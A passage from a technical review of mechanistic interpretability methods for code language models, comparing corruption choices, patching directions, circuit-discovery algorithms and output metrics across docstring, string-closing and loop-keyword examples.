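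Both programs used the same names, as they do when a researcher swaps only the values in the two-variable example. To move the 8 to the right line, the model must match the `b` in `q = b` with the `b` in `b = 8`. Any component that helps with this match but does not carry the number would have the same activation in both runs, so patching it would have no effect. The head results therefore show the path the number takes, but may omit components that determine that path.

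Wu and colleagues studied names in a separate experiment. They looked for directions in the residual stream from which a simple classifier could predict either the number or the variable name. They kept 10 directions for numbers and 26 for names, and swapped only the components along those directions between an original and a counterfactual program. The swaps succeeded in 92.17% of cases for numbers and 87.08% for names. This is causal evidence that the model represents names separately from numbers and uses them, but it does not identify the heads that write the names.

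The choice of programs mattered as well as the choice of edit. Early in training, the model learned to predict the number on the first line, which was right surprisingly often, and the finished model kept this shortcut. When the answer to a longer chain was on the first line, the number went directly to the final colon in layer 1. The researchers therefore analyzed individual heads using only programs with the answer after line 2, because an average over all programs would have mixed two mechanisms.

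The shortcut also affected generalisation. When the answer was beyond the first lines, the model stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 assignments, although it had trained on chains of at most four. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell as chains got longer, and it dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines.

Some gaps in the results have causes other than shared activations. For chains of four assignments, the researchers could not trace the number past the second assignment when they patched one position at a time, even though the two programs contained different numbers. The model may have carried the number along several routes, so that replacing it at one position was not enough. The model had never seen ordinary Python or English, and its variables were single letters, so a model trained on real code could well use other methods.

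### Code that contradicts its comment

A pair can also hold the code fixed and change what a comment says about it. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, built 45 sets of three Python snippets to test what models do when code and natural language disagree. In each set, one snippet is consistent, one has a misleading cue such as a comment or function name, and one has altered code. This illustration follows their example of even and odd numbers:

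| Version | Comment | Returned expression | Result for 4 | Result the comment suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | `# is n even` | `n % 2 == 0` | `True` | `True` |
| Changed cue | `# is n odd` | `n % 2 == 0` | `True` | `False` |
| Changed code | `# is n even` | `n % 2 == 1` | `False` | `True` |

Each changed snippet differs from the consistent one in only one or two places, and the changed parts have equal token counts in the tokenizers of all four models. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. When asked for the output of the program, they gave the following shares of correct answers:

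| Model | Consistent | Changed cue | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

The average drop was 39.7 percentage points, and many of the wrong answers matched the cue. The models made similar errors when they wrote unit tests. Some of their tests passed only because the code and the cue agreed on the inputs used, so those tests would not reveal the conflict to a programmer.

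These percentages overstate how often such conflicts would mislead a model in general. Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a pair only if at least one of the four models answered the consistent version correctly and followed the cue in the conflicting one. That rule alone guarantees that at least a quarter of all combinations of model and pair go from right to wrong.

The researchers then patched the residual stream in both directions, with these median results for output prediction:

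| Site | Layer with the best recovery | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words or code | About 2 | 1.01 |
| Tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| Last token | 23–26 | 1.00 |

As in the string-closing example, the results in the first and last rows were predictable, so the tokens in between are more informative. In one pair, changing "even" to "odd" in the cue had an effect at the `0` in the code's parity test, so information about the cue had reached the code. Half of the 720 patching runs had at most one such token. The median recovery of 0.52 covers only tokens that passed a threshold of 0.3, so it does not represent all the tokens in between.

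Patching can't locate where the model processes whatever is the same in both runs, which is the code when only the cue changes and the cue when only the code changes.

The sets also lack a fourth version, with both "odd" and `== 1`, in which the comment and the code would agree. Without it, a component that responds to the word "odd" is hard to distinguish from one that detects a contradiction. Both would respond differently to the consistent snippet and the snippet with the changed cue, but only the component that responds to "odd" would respond to the fourth version.

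### A keyword without its construct

Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, had the opposite aim to a study that varies a word. He wanted to hold a keyword constant and change whether it does its usual job. A neuron that is active in code with a `break` statement might respond to the act of leaving a loop, or just to the word `break`. To tell these apart, he wrote snippets in which the word appears without the statement:

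```python
x = 42  # break
{"break": True}
print("break time")
```

He used the eight-layer sparse model that OpenAI released with Gao and colleagues' study. For 43 kinds of Python syntax and 63 built-in objects, such as `print` and `ValueError`, he recorded which of the 2,048 outputs of each MLP layer were active at the last token. He kept those that were active consistently across many programs containing the concept. Where the concept had a suitable keyword, he compared this set with the outputs that were active for the keyword alone:

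- **Concept only:** active for the construct, but not for the bare keyword.
- **Shared:** active for both.
- **Token only:** active for the bare keyword, but not for the construct.

The clearest results came from layer 5 at the strictest setting. For six simple statements, including `break`, `pass` and `import`, 62.5% of the active outputs were concept only. For 18 constructs that usually need more structure, such as loops and function definitions, the share was 58.2%. For built-in objects, the share was zero.

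The 62.5% is 10 of 16 outputs, counted across all six statements. With a much lower activation threshold, the share in the same layer was 30.4% for the simple statements and 9.0% for the other constructs. Syntax had a larger concept-only share than built-in objects at every setting, so the direction of the difference is better supported than its size.

Unlike patching, this method counts outputs that respond in both conditions. But a "shared" output may have different values in the two conditions, because Wilam ignored the sign of the activation. For example, the quote type classifier in the string-closing circuit indicates the type of quote by its sign. An output that behaved this way would count as shared, although patching could detect the difference.

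The method also doesn't test whether the model uses any of these outputs, because Wilam did not remove or patch them. He describes his study as observational. He examined only the MLP layers at the last token, so the results exclude anything the attention heads did. He also misstates the number of combinations of 43 syntactic concepts and 63 built-in objects as 1,276, when it is 2,709. At 50 prompts per combination, his 63,800 prompts cannot cover them all.

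Patching could test whether the concept-only outputs affect what the model writes next, but suitable pairs would be hard to build. Removing a keyword's function usually requires changing the punctuation or words around it, which can change the token count and introduce other differences between the snippets.

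## Does the kind of replacement change the circuit?

After choosing the task and the tokens to change, a researcher still has to decide whether to replace those tokens with another argument name, random noise or nothing. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, mention studies that used noise and others that used zeros, and see no consensus on best practice.

### Six replacements

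The table uses the docstring example, in which the right answer is `shape` because it follows `size` in the function's definition.

| Replacement | In the docstring task | What it removes | Is the result familiar to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name already in the snippet | Swap `shape` with `obj` | Which argument follows `size` | Yes |
| Another valid name | Put `price` in place of `shape` | The same, and the fact that `shape` is an argument | Yes |
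| Random names throughout | Put new words in the definition and the docstring | Everything about the original names, including the match between the two places | Mostly, but the docstring now describes arguments the function lacks |
| Gaussian noise | Add random numbers to the vector for `shape` | Most of the word's identity | No |
| An average | Fix a head's output at its mean over many snippets | Whatever varies among those snippets | Often not |
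| Zero | Set a head's output to zero | Everything the head writes | No |

Replacement names and noise enter at the input, and the model computes the corrupted activations from there. An average or a zero directly replaces a component's activation.

Suppose a head writes 11 to some channel when the snippet contains the right name and 9 when it contains a wrong one. Patching in the corrupted activation lowers the value by 2. Patching in the average over equal numbers of both kinds of snippet lowers it by 1, and patching in zero lowers it by 11. Most of the drop to zero is unrelated to the name, and later layers may depend on a value near 10 in every snippet.

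Nanda's *How to Think About Activation Patching* describes a model as a huge mass of circuits, many of which are active on any given input. Setting a component's activation to zero can therefore disturb every circuit that uses the component, whereas patching in its activation from a nearly identical valid snippet leaves most of them unchanged.

Noise creates a different problem. The corrupted snippet has no right answer of its own, because the noisy vector doesn't correspond to any word. Zhang and Nanda add noise to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input, and scale it to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. About nine tenths of the variance in the resulting vector is then noise.

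Even ordinary words can differ in how familiar they are. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) controls for this in a copying task on five open Pythia models. The researchers sorted tokens into frequency bands and drew each replacement from the same band as the clean tokens. They replaced only the five tokens of the repeated prefix that triggers copying, and never with a token that already occurred in the clean sequence. Matching frequency in a docstring pair would mean replacing `shape` with a word that is about as common. Otherwise the patch may also reflect how the model handles rare words.

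### A new name against noise

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting prompts in the docstring task. In 200 instances, they corrupted only C, the right answer, where it occurs in the definition. In one version they replaced it with a random single-token word, and in the other they added noise to its embedding. They then copied each head's clean output at each position into the corrupted run, one at a time. They counted a head as detected at a position if its effect was two standard deviations away from the mean effect. They detected heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last `param` with every combination of replacement and metric. The table lists the other heads.

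| Replacement | Metric | Heads at C in the definition | Other heads at the last `param` |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | Logit difference | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5 | 2.3, 3.5 |
| New name | Probability | none | none |
| New name | KL divergence | none | 2.3 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 0.5 | 1.4, 1.5, 2.2, 2.3, 3.7 |
| Noise | Probability | none | none |
| Noise | KL divergence | none | 2.2, 2.3, 3.5 |

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. Patching with noise and the logit difference also detected two early heads at other positions and four heads with negative effects at the last `param`.

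Heads 3.0 and 3.6, which copy the answer to the output, usually had the largest effects. Either replacement would have identified the same strongest heads. The two replacements disagree about the weaker heads, but they agree completely when the metric is probability.

The noise experiment found head 1.4, which belongs to the original circuit, but possibly for the wrong reason. At the last `param`, the head's role is to fetch B, the name in the previous docstring line, and neither corruption changed B. If the head did only that, its output would hardly differ between the two runs. The experiment may have detected it because noise at C changed where it attends.

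A missing head is also weak evidence, because the threshold depends on the spread of all the effects. A few very large effects can raise the threshold above a moderate one.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training and so disrupts its internal mechanisms. They call their evidence tentative, and it comes from GPT-2 small on English sentences, not docstrings. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Heads called name movers attend to the right name and copy it. On 500 clean sentences, these heads gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention.

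When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the answer became "John", and the name movers attended to it much as they had attended to "Mary" before the swap. When the researchers added noise to the second "John" instead, the name movers split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the values of the heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after the name swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after noise. Noise also made head 0.10, a layer 0 head that reads the noised embedding directly, look harmful even though it helps with the task.

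These results support the explanation for that task. It is unknown whether the same thing happened to the docstring heads, because the docstring experiment reports which heads passed the threshold but doesn't examine their attention.

Their results on years are less clear-cut than their summary of them. In "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", they replaced 45 with 01 or added noise to it, and they describe the resulting sets of heads as mostly disjoint. But when they measured the logit difference, each method detected five helpful heads, three of which were the same. The methods differed more clearly on harmful heads, since noise detected three and token replacement detected none.

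A researcher can't simply correct for noise, because the direction of its effect varies between tasks. In factual recall, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacing the subject did. In addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did.

The choice of token can matter as much as the kind of replacement. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John" to "Mary", they found one of the three name movers and three of the four heads that steer them. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names, they found all three name movers and none of the steering heads using the logit difference.

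### Names against zeros in ACDC

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It works backwards from the output, one connection at a time:

1. Replace what the connection carries with its value from the corrupted run.
2. Measure how much further the output has moved from the full model's output.
3. If the change is below a threshold τ, leave the corrupted value in place for good. Otherwise put the clean value back.

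With G for the full model, H for the current circuit and H_new for the circuit without the connection, the test for removal is:

D_KL(G‖H_new) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ

The ACDC experiment on the docstring task used a corrupted set called "random_random", which had random names in both the definition and the docstring. At τ = 0.095, ACDC reduced the model's 1,377 connections to 34. The remaining heads included 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6 from the original circuit, as well as 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added later to improve performance. Heads 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 were missing.

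This circuit resembles the manual one but doesn't do the task well. Its mean logit difference is −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it gives a wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. The manual circuit, cut down to its 37 connections, scores −1.6.

They also ran the search with zeros instead of corrupted activations. The following results are for the same threshold, τ = 0.067, with ACDC set to maximise the logit difference:

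| | Random names | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Connections kept | 98 | 177 |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0.67 | 3.35 |
| Mean logit difference | 0.32 | −2.895 |

With zeros, the search kept more connections and still matched the model less well. Only the replacement changed, so the difference comes from it.

When ACDC replaces a component's output with its output on a snippet with random names, the component still supplies information about the parts of the docstring that both snippets share, such as `def` and `param`. Replacing the output with zeros removes that information too, so the remaining circuit has to supply it. Zeros can therefore lead to different heads without those heads being wrong.

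Conmy and colleagues also scored each search by how well it ranked the manual circuit's connections above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5, but they drew the curves pessimistically, so a score below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean a ranking worse than chance. With KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.982 with random names and 0.906 with zeros. Subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep, fell from 0.937 to 0.428. A third method, based on gradients alone, has the same score of 0.805 in both tables, which is odd because its formula gives different importance scores for the two replacements.

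This comparison favours random names because the manual circuit came from experiments with replaced names. The reference version leaves out heads 0.2 and 0.4 because they make no difference when only names change. But zeroing head 0.2 would remove the information that a name follows `param`, which a later head needs. A search with zeros could therefore keep head 0.2 for a good reason and score lower as a result.

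### An average, and only successful prompts

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* presents a method that doesn't patch each component in turn. It splits a head's output into its mean over the random_random snippets and its deviation from that mean. It then carries both parts through the equations of the later layers. At a later head t, the deviation has become β_t and the rest γ_t. The relevance of a head s to a set of later heads T is:

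R(s, T) = Σ_t ‖β_t‖₁ / ‖γ_t‖₁

The sum is over the heads t in T, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The search begins at the output, where it scores heads by their contribution to the task metric. In each round it selects the most relevant heads, drops those the circuit doesn't need, and makes the remaining ones the targets for the next round. The formula ignores signs, so a head that works against the right answer can score as highly as one that supports it.

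The docstring model often picks a wrong name, so the researchers used only prompts that it answered correctly. They report these scores, each of which is the logit of the right name minus the highest logit among the wrong names. The last column applies their faithfulness formula to the scores, dividing the circuit's gain over a model with no heads by the full model's gain over the same baseline.

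| Heads left intact | Score | Right answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.661 | 100% | 100% |
| None | −2.095 | 0% | 0% |
| The original eight | 2.884 | 54% | 86.5% |
| The original eight and three more | 3.524 | 66% | 97.6% |
| The circuit from contextual decomposition | 3.235 | 57% | 92.6% |

The new circuit scores higher than the original eight-head circuit and lower than the eleven-head one. Its size is also between theirs, so the scores don't show that the method chooses better heads. Faithfulness looks impressive for all three circuits, but each fails on at least a third of the prompts that the full model gets right.

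The score of 3.661 is hard to reconcile with the average of about 0.5 that Heimersheim and Janiak found for the same model, as did Conmy and colleagues. Leaving out the prompts the model got wrong raises the average, but hardly by this much. If the model got 60% of prompts right and those averaged 3.661, the failures would have to average about −4.2 to bring the overall average down to 0.5. The studies may have calculated the score differently, so it is safer to compare numbers only within this table.

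The baseline of −2.095 also needs some caution, because the same number appears in the paper's table for the task with years. The score in that task is a difference between probabilities, so it can't fall below −1. The number probably belongs to the docstring task and got into the other table by mistake.

The researchers also tried zeros instead of averages. On docstrings, averages tended to give more faithful circuits. Like the ACDC result, this supports using a replacement that keeps the general form of the task.

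### What explains the different lists of heads?

The next table compares the lists. The two columns for Zhang and Nanda use the logit difference and include only the heads that their paper names. The ACDC column uses τ = 0.095. "Added" marks the three heads that Heimersheim and Janiak included later.

| Head | Original circuit | Zhang and Nanda, new name | Zhang and Nanda, noise | ACDC, random names | Contextual decomposition, average |
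|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | | yes | | | yes |
| 0.1 | added | yes | | | yes |
| 0.2 | yes | | | | |
| 0.4 | yes | | | | |
| 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.0 | added | | | yes | yes |
| 1.2 | yes | | | | yes |
| 1.4 | yes | | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.5 | | | yes | | |
| 2.0 | yes | | | yes | |
| 2.2 | | | yes | | |
| 2.3 | added | yes | yes | | yes |
| 3.0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
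| 3.5 | | yes | | | |
| 3.6 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3.7 | | | yes | | |

Zhang and Nanda changed only the kind of replacement between the new-name and noise columns, so that change accounts for the differences. Heads 0.0, 0.1 and 3.5 appear in only one of the columns, and heads 1.4, 1.5, 2.2 and 3.7 appear only in the other.

The choice of tokens explains why neither column contains head 2.0. That head carries information about which name comes before C, and Heimersheim and Janiak changed only C. The choice also explains why heads 0.2 and 0.4 appear only in the original circuit, since the two researchers found those heads with separate experiments. AutoCircuit's list of connections has the same limit. It assigns no position to one possible input to head 2.0, from the comma after B, with a note that the comma doesn't seem to vary.

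Head 1.2 is missing from the ACDC column because of the search settings. Conmy and colleagues recovered it with the same random names when they lowered the threshold to 0.005, which kept 258 connections.

The remaining differences between ACDC and contextual decomposition have no clear cause. Both used random_random snippets, but one took individual activations and the other an average. They also differed in search method, threshold and choice of prompts. The list of heads for contextual decomposition is itself uncertain, because head 1.4 appears twice among its ten entries. The paper gives the circuit's size as 31.3% of the model, or 10 of 32 heads, so the second 1.4 may be a misprint for another head, plausibly 2.0.

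All these comparisons are from 2023 and 2024 and use one small model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports that the original docstring circuit passes a test of minimality, which checks whether a circuit has parts it doesn't need. This result doesn't show which replacement is best.

### Which way does the patch go?

The lists also differ in patching direction. Heimersheim and Janiak published noising results, obtained by copying corrupted activations into the clean run. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, which copies clean activations into the corrupted run. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* also introduces patching in the denoising direction.

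Consider two heads, P and Q. In one model the answer requires both, and in the other either is enough.

| P | Q | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Right | Right |
| Clean | Corrupted | Wrong | Right |
| Corrupted | Clean | Wrong | Right |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Wrong | Wrong |

Noising starts in the top row and corrupts one head, so it reveals the heads only if both are required. Denoising starts in the bottom row and restores one head, so it reveals them only if either one is enough on its own.

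The same reasoning works for a metric m(p, q), where 1 stands for a clean head and 0 for a corrupted one:

- Noising effect of P = m(1, 1) − m(0, 1)
- Denoising effect of P = m(1, 0) − m(0, 0)

If the heads simply add to the score, the two effects are equal. This could be why heads 3.0 and 3.6 appeared in both directions.

Which case applies can depend on the replacement. In the docstring circuit, the model compares information about B stored at C with information about B stored at the last `param`. If a corrupted snippet replaces B only in the definition, restoring the information at C should be enough to bring back the match. If a second snippet also replaces B in the docstring, with a different word, restoring either place alone leaves the other wrong. The same head would then show up under denoising with the first snippet but not the second.

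ACDC patches in the noising direction, but each change stays in place while it tests the next. Conmy and colleagues tested it on a toy model with two heads, either of which could do the task alone. ACDC removed the first head it tried, because the second could still do the task, and then had to keep the second. The search order therefore determined which head it found.

Patching in both directions solves the problem for single heads in these simple cases, but it can't reveal every combination of three or more heads. Testing pairs is practical only in small models. The docstring model has 496 pairs of heads, while GPT-2 small already has 10,296.

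### Choosing a replacement

A good default replacement is a token that could fill the same slot, is about as common as the original, and gives the corrupted snippet its own correct answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend this kind of replacement whenever possible, and Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to ablation in most situations. If the question is which of several names the model selects, a name already in the snippet is a more precise replacement than a new one, because it leaves the set of names unchanged.

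There are several exceptions:

- **No suitable token exists.** Zhang and Nanda accept noise where the tokens can't be aligned or have no counterpart. Given their docstring results, a researcher should put more trust in the few strongest heads than in the rest of the list.
- **Both snippets need the component in the same way.** No choice of name within the pair will reveal it. An average over varied code can, which is one reason OpenAI used averages to prune its models.
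- **The component depends only on position.** In experiments on small transformers compiled from known programs, Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the positional embeddings in the corrupted inputs as well, or the search would have missed such components.
- **Zero has a clear meaning in the model.** In those same compiled transformers, zeros let ACDC recover both known circuits perfectly, while corrupted inputs gave ranking scores of only 0.679 and 0.200. A likely reason is that zero in such a model often means that a feature is absent. A language model trained on code gives no such guarantee.

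## What should be measured at the answer position?

After a patch, the model outputs thousands of logits. The researcher has to reduce them to one number that shows how far the patch moved the output towards the clean output. The same patch can look strong or weak depending on how that number is calculated.

The examples below use a choice between two Python keywords. `break` leaves a loop, and `continue` skips to its next round. This clean snippet is an illustration:

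```python
for n in values:
    # on zero, stop
    if n == 0:
```

The prompt ends with the indentation of the next line, where `break` should follow. In the corrupted snippet, the comment is `# on zero, skip`, and the answer is `continue`.

### Six metrics

Let ℓ(t) be the logit of token t, and P(t) its probability after softmax, which is exp ℓ(t) divided by the sum of exp ℓ(u) over every token u in the vocabulary. Let r be the right answer to the clean snippet and w the foil, the wrong answer it is compared with. These labels stay fixed in all three runs, so r is `break` even when the model reads the corrupted snippet.

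| Metric | Formula | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | ℓ(r) − ℓ(w) | Which of the two logits moved, or what happened to other tokens |
| Probability | P(r) | Harm from a component when P(r) is already near zero |
| Log-probability | ln P(r) | Further gains when P(r) is already near one |
| Cross-entropy | Average of −ln P(r) over snippets | The same, and how unevenly the snippets contribute |
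| KL divergence from the clean output | Σ_t P_clean(t) · ln [P_clean(t) / P(t)] | Whether the clean output was right |
| Accuracy | Share of snippets where r has the highest logit | Any change that leaves the top token in place |

The logit difference equals ln [P(r) / P(w)], because the sum over the vocabulary cancels. A difference of 3 means the right answer is about 20 times as likely as the wrong one.

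Recovery puts any of these metrics, here called m, on a common scale:

recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean value scores 1. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. The clean output has a KL divergence of zero from itself, so the formula for that metric becomes 1 − D_patched / D_corrupted.

In noising, the same formula gives 1 for a patch with no effect and 0 for one that moves the output all the way to that of the other prompt. Some studies define the ratio differently. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) divides the change caused by the patch by the unpatched value minus the value on the other prompt, so a patch with no effect scores 0 and one with the full effect scores −1.

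### One patch, several scores

Suppose that the two keywords have these invented logits:

| Run | `break` | `continue` | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 11 | +3 |
| Corrupted | 11 | 14 | −3 |
| Patched | 11 | 12.5 | −1.5 |

If these were the only two tokens in the vocabulary, the patch would get the following scores. Cross-entropy is left out because, for a single pair, it is the log-probability with the sign changed.

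| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | −3 | −1.5 | 25% |
| Probability of `break` | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.182 | 15% |
| Log-probability of `break` | −0.049 | −3.049 | −1.701 | 45% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 2.715 | 1.439 | 47% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The patch lowered the logit of `continue` and left the logit of `break` unchanged. A different patch that raised `break` to 12.5 and left `continue` at 14 would produce the same table, so a researcher claiming that a head promotes `break` has to report the two logits separately.

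In a real vocabulary, other tokens also receive some of the probability. If together they received as much as a single token with a logit of 14, recovery measured by probability would fall from 15% to 3%, while recovery measured by logit difference would stay at 25%.

Contributions to the logit difference also roughly add up, which is another advantage. Four patches that each raise it by 1.5 would together close the gap of 6, and each scores 25% on its own. By probability, each scores only 15% on its own, and the four individual scores add up to 60%, because probability changes slowly near zero and one and quickly in between. If the four patches are applied one after another, they add 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. Measuring by probability therefore gives a single strong component more credit than several weak ones that do the same work together. This may partly explain why the docstring experiment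 with probability detected only the two strongest heads.

### The floor under probability

Zhang and Nanda recommend against measuring probability, mainly because it can hide components that work against the right answer. They show this with two such attention heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, on the sentences in which John gives a book to Mary.

When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. To be detected, a harmful head's effect had to be at least two standard deviations below the mean, at −0.027, which would bring the probability almost to zero. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it was missed when measuring probability but detected when measuring logit difference.

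Replacing all the names with three unrelated ones made the limit even tighter. The original answer then had a probability of about 0.0005, so a harmful head could lower it by only that much, and probability detected neither head. The logit difference could still detect both. Like the logit difference, log-probability has no lower bound, but it can't rise above zero. In the two-token example, raising the logit difference from 3 to 6 adds only 0.046 to the log-probability of `break`.

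The metric can also change which tokens appear to matter. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and measured the ratio of the total effect at the subject's last token to the total effect at its middle tokens. When they corrupted prompts by replacing the subject, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they used noise instead, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect only by logit difference.

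One argument for the logit difference uses an imagined head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head makes "Mary" more likely, but it doesn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John". Patching it would change the logit and probability of "Mary", but not the difference between the two names' logits. Leaving this head out helps a researcher who wants to know how the model selects a name, but one who wants the whole mechanism would miss part of it.

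KL divergence would include the head, because it compares the whole output distribution with the clean one. Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable metric for finding circuits. However, it treats the clean output as the standard even when that output is wrong. The docstring model picks the wrong name on 44% of prompts, and on those prompts a circuit improves its KL score by making the same mistake. KL divergence is therefore suitable if the aim is to reproduce the model's behavior, but it doesn't measure how well the circuit does the task.

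### `break` and `continue` in Gemma-2 2B

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation*, a study listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this choice in Google's open model Gemma-2 2B. It uses direct logit attribution to find candidate attention heads and activation patching to test them.

Direct logit attribution measures what a component writes straight into the output. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) gives the version for a logit difference, which it uses to study how Gemma 2B chooses between verb forms such as "has" and "have":

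attribution of c = f_c · W_U[r] − f_c · W_U[w]

Here f_c is the vector that component c adds to the residual stream at the last token. W_U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, and W_U[t] is its column for token t. The calculation needs only one run of the model, but it omits any effect a component has through later components. In the docstring circuit, it would probably rank the argument movers highly but not head 2.0, whose output determines where the argument movers attend.

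For `break`, patching the five top-ranked heads together recovered 25.4% of the gap in logit difference (95% confidence interval 15.3% to 34.1%, over 100 randomly paired prompts). For `continue`, the equivalent patch barely changed the logit difference, and recovery was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The small change came from the logit of `break`, not from suppression of `continue`.

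The study concludes that the heads are causally involved but don't select the keyword directly, and that the two predictions rely on qualitatively different mechanisms. The first conclusion required looking at the logits separately, since a recovery figure alone would not have supported it. The second is harder to support with these results because, if the heads that matter for `continue` act through later components, direct attribution would not have identified them.

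A single mechanism could also produce this pattern. The model might compute a signal for `break` and default to `continue` when that signal is absent. Patches would then change the logit of `break` whichever keyword was correct. One could test this by patching every head in turn and recording both logits each time.

If the random pairing could match any `break` prompt with any `continue` prompt, the two snippets also differed in their variable names and conditions. The copied activations would carry those differences along with the choice of keyword.

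### One wrong answer or many?

In OpenAI's two-way tasks, the foil follows from the pair, because the wrong answer for one snippet is the right answer for the other. The docstring task has at least five wrong names for each prompt. The researchers who introduced it compared the right name, C, with whichever wrong name had the highest logit:

ℓ(C) − max ℓ(w), over all wrong names w

The wrong names included every other argument in the definition and the docstring, as well as the replacement names from the corrupted snippets. The researchers recomputed the maximum over these names each time, so the foil could change between prompts and between patches.

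A positive value of this metric means that C has a higher logit than every other name. With a single fixed foil, the value could be positive even if a third name had a higher logit than both. But taking the maximum can hide a patch's effect. Suppose `shape`, the right answer, has a logit of 10, `size` has 9.5 and `obj` has 9.4. If `size` were the fixed foil, a patch that lowers its logit by 2 would raise the difference from 0.5 to 2.5. With the maximum, `obj` becomes the new foil and the difference rises only to 0.6.

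Chance is also below zero on this measure. If a model gave six names random logits with a standard deviation of 1, the right name's logit would on average be 1.16 below the highest of the other five. The full model's average of 0.5 is therefore further above chance than it looks. Averages calculated with one foil also can't be compared with averages that use the maximum over several.

Zhang and Nanda define the foil as the right answer to the corrupted prompt. When the corruption replaces `shape` with `price`, the foil is `price`, which the clean snippet doesn't contain. The logit difference then depends on both which argument comes after `size` and which words are arguments at all. Head 2.3 attends to all the arguments equally, so it would favour `shape` in the clean run and `price` in the corrupted one without any information about which argument comes next. This could be why it passed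 the threshold in their experiment.

Swapping `shape` and `obj` in the definition, as Nanda suggested, would fix this, because a head that promotes every argument equally would then add the same amount to both logits. Using `obj` as the foil would not be enough on its own, since the corrupted snippet would still lack `shape`.

The experiment doesn't explain why the model produces a name at all, rather than `def`, a bracket or a comma. The docstring researchers deliberately set this question aside, and two parts of the design exclude it. The cue for a name, `:param`, is the same in both snippets, so patching misses components that respond only to it. The right answer and the foil are also both names, so the effect of a component that promotes names in general cancels out of the difference.

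A researcher who wanted to study this question would have to change both the corruption and the foil. In this docstring style, `:return` introduces the description of the function's result, and a colon usually follows it. Replacing the last `param` with `return` would make the colon the right answer, and the metric could compare it with all the names at once:

ln [Σ exp ℓ(n), over all argument names n] − ℓ(`:`)

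If each keyword is one token, the pair is aligned. But the changed token is also the last one, so patches at earlier positions would have no effect.

### What does a loss of 0.15 mean?

Gao and colleagues found circuits by pruning and measured them with cross-entropy instead of the logit difference. Their target was an average cross-entropy of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.86 for the right token. Because the target is an average, a circuit can meet it and still fail on some sequences. For example, a circuit that gave the right token a probability of 0.99 on nine sequences and 0.25 on the tenth would just meet the target.

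Whether a circuit reaches the target probability of 0.86 depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose the correct token is `")` and a circuit gives it a probability of 0.45, with 0.05 going to `')` and the remaining half to words that continue the string. Over the whole vocabulary, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.45, or 0.80, and the circuit misses the target. Over the two closing tokens alone, the correct token has a probability of 0.9, so the cross-entropy is 0.11 and the circuit meets the target.

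Gao and colleagues call their tasks binary predictions and minimise "task cross entropy", which could mean a loss over the two candidate tokens or over the whole vocabulary. The two-token version would suit tasks like string closing, where neither answer is certain to come next. But pruning can also reach a low whole-vocabulary loss when the required token is unlikely. In the replication *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, that loss was below 0.05 on a nonsense task whose required words were "is" and "when". The replication also used the whole vocabulary for its ordinary pronoun task, but only two tokens for the other two ordinary tasks. Anyone comparing circuit sizes between studies should check that they define the loss the same way.

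If the loss is taken over two tokens, and every sequence has the same loss, 0.15 corresponds to a logit difference of about 1.8. A circuit doesn't have to produce that difference by itself, though. Gao and colleagues found that their pruned models were often poorly calibrated, so they fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits before measuring the loss:

ℓ′ = a · ℓ + b

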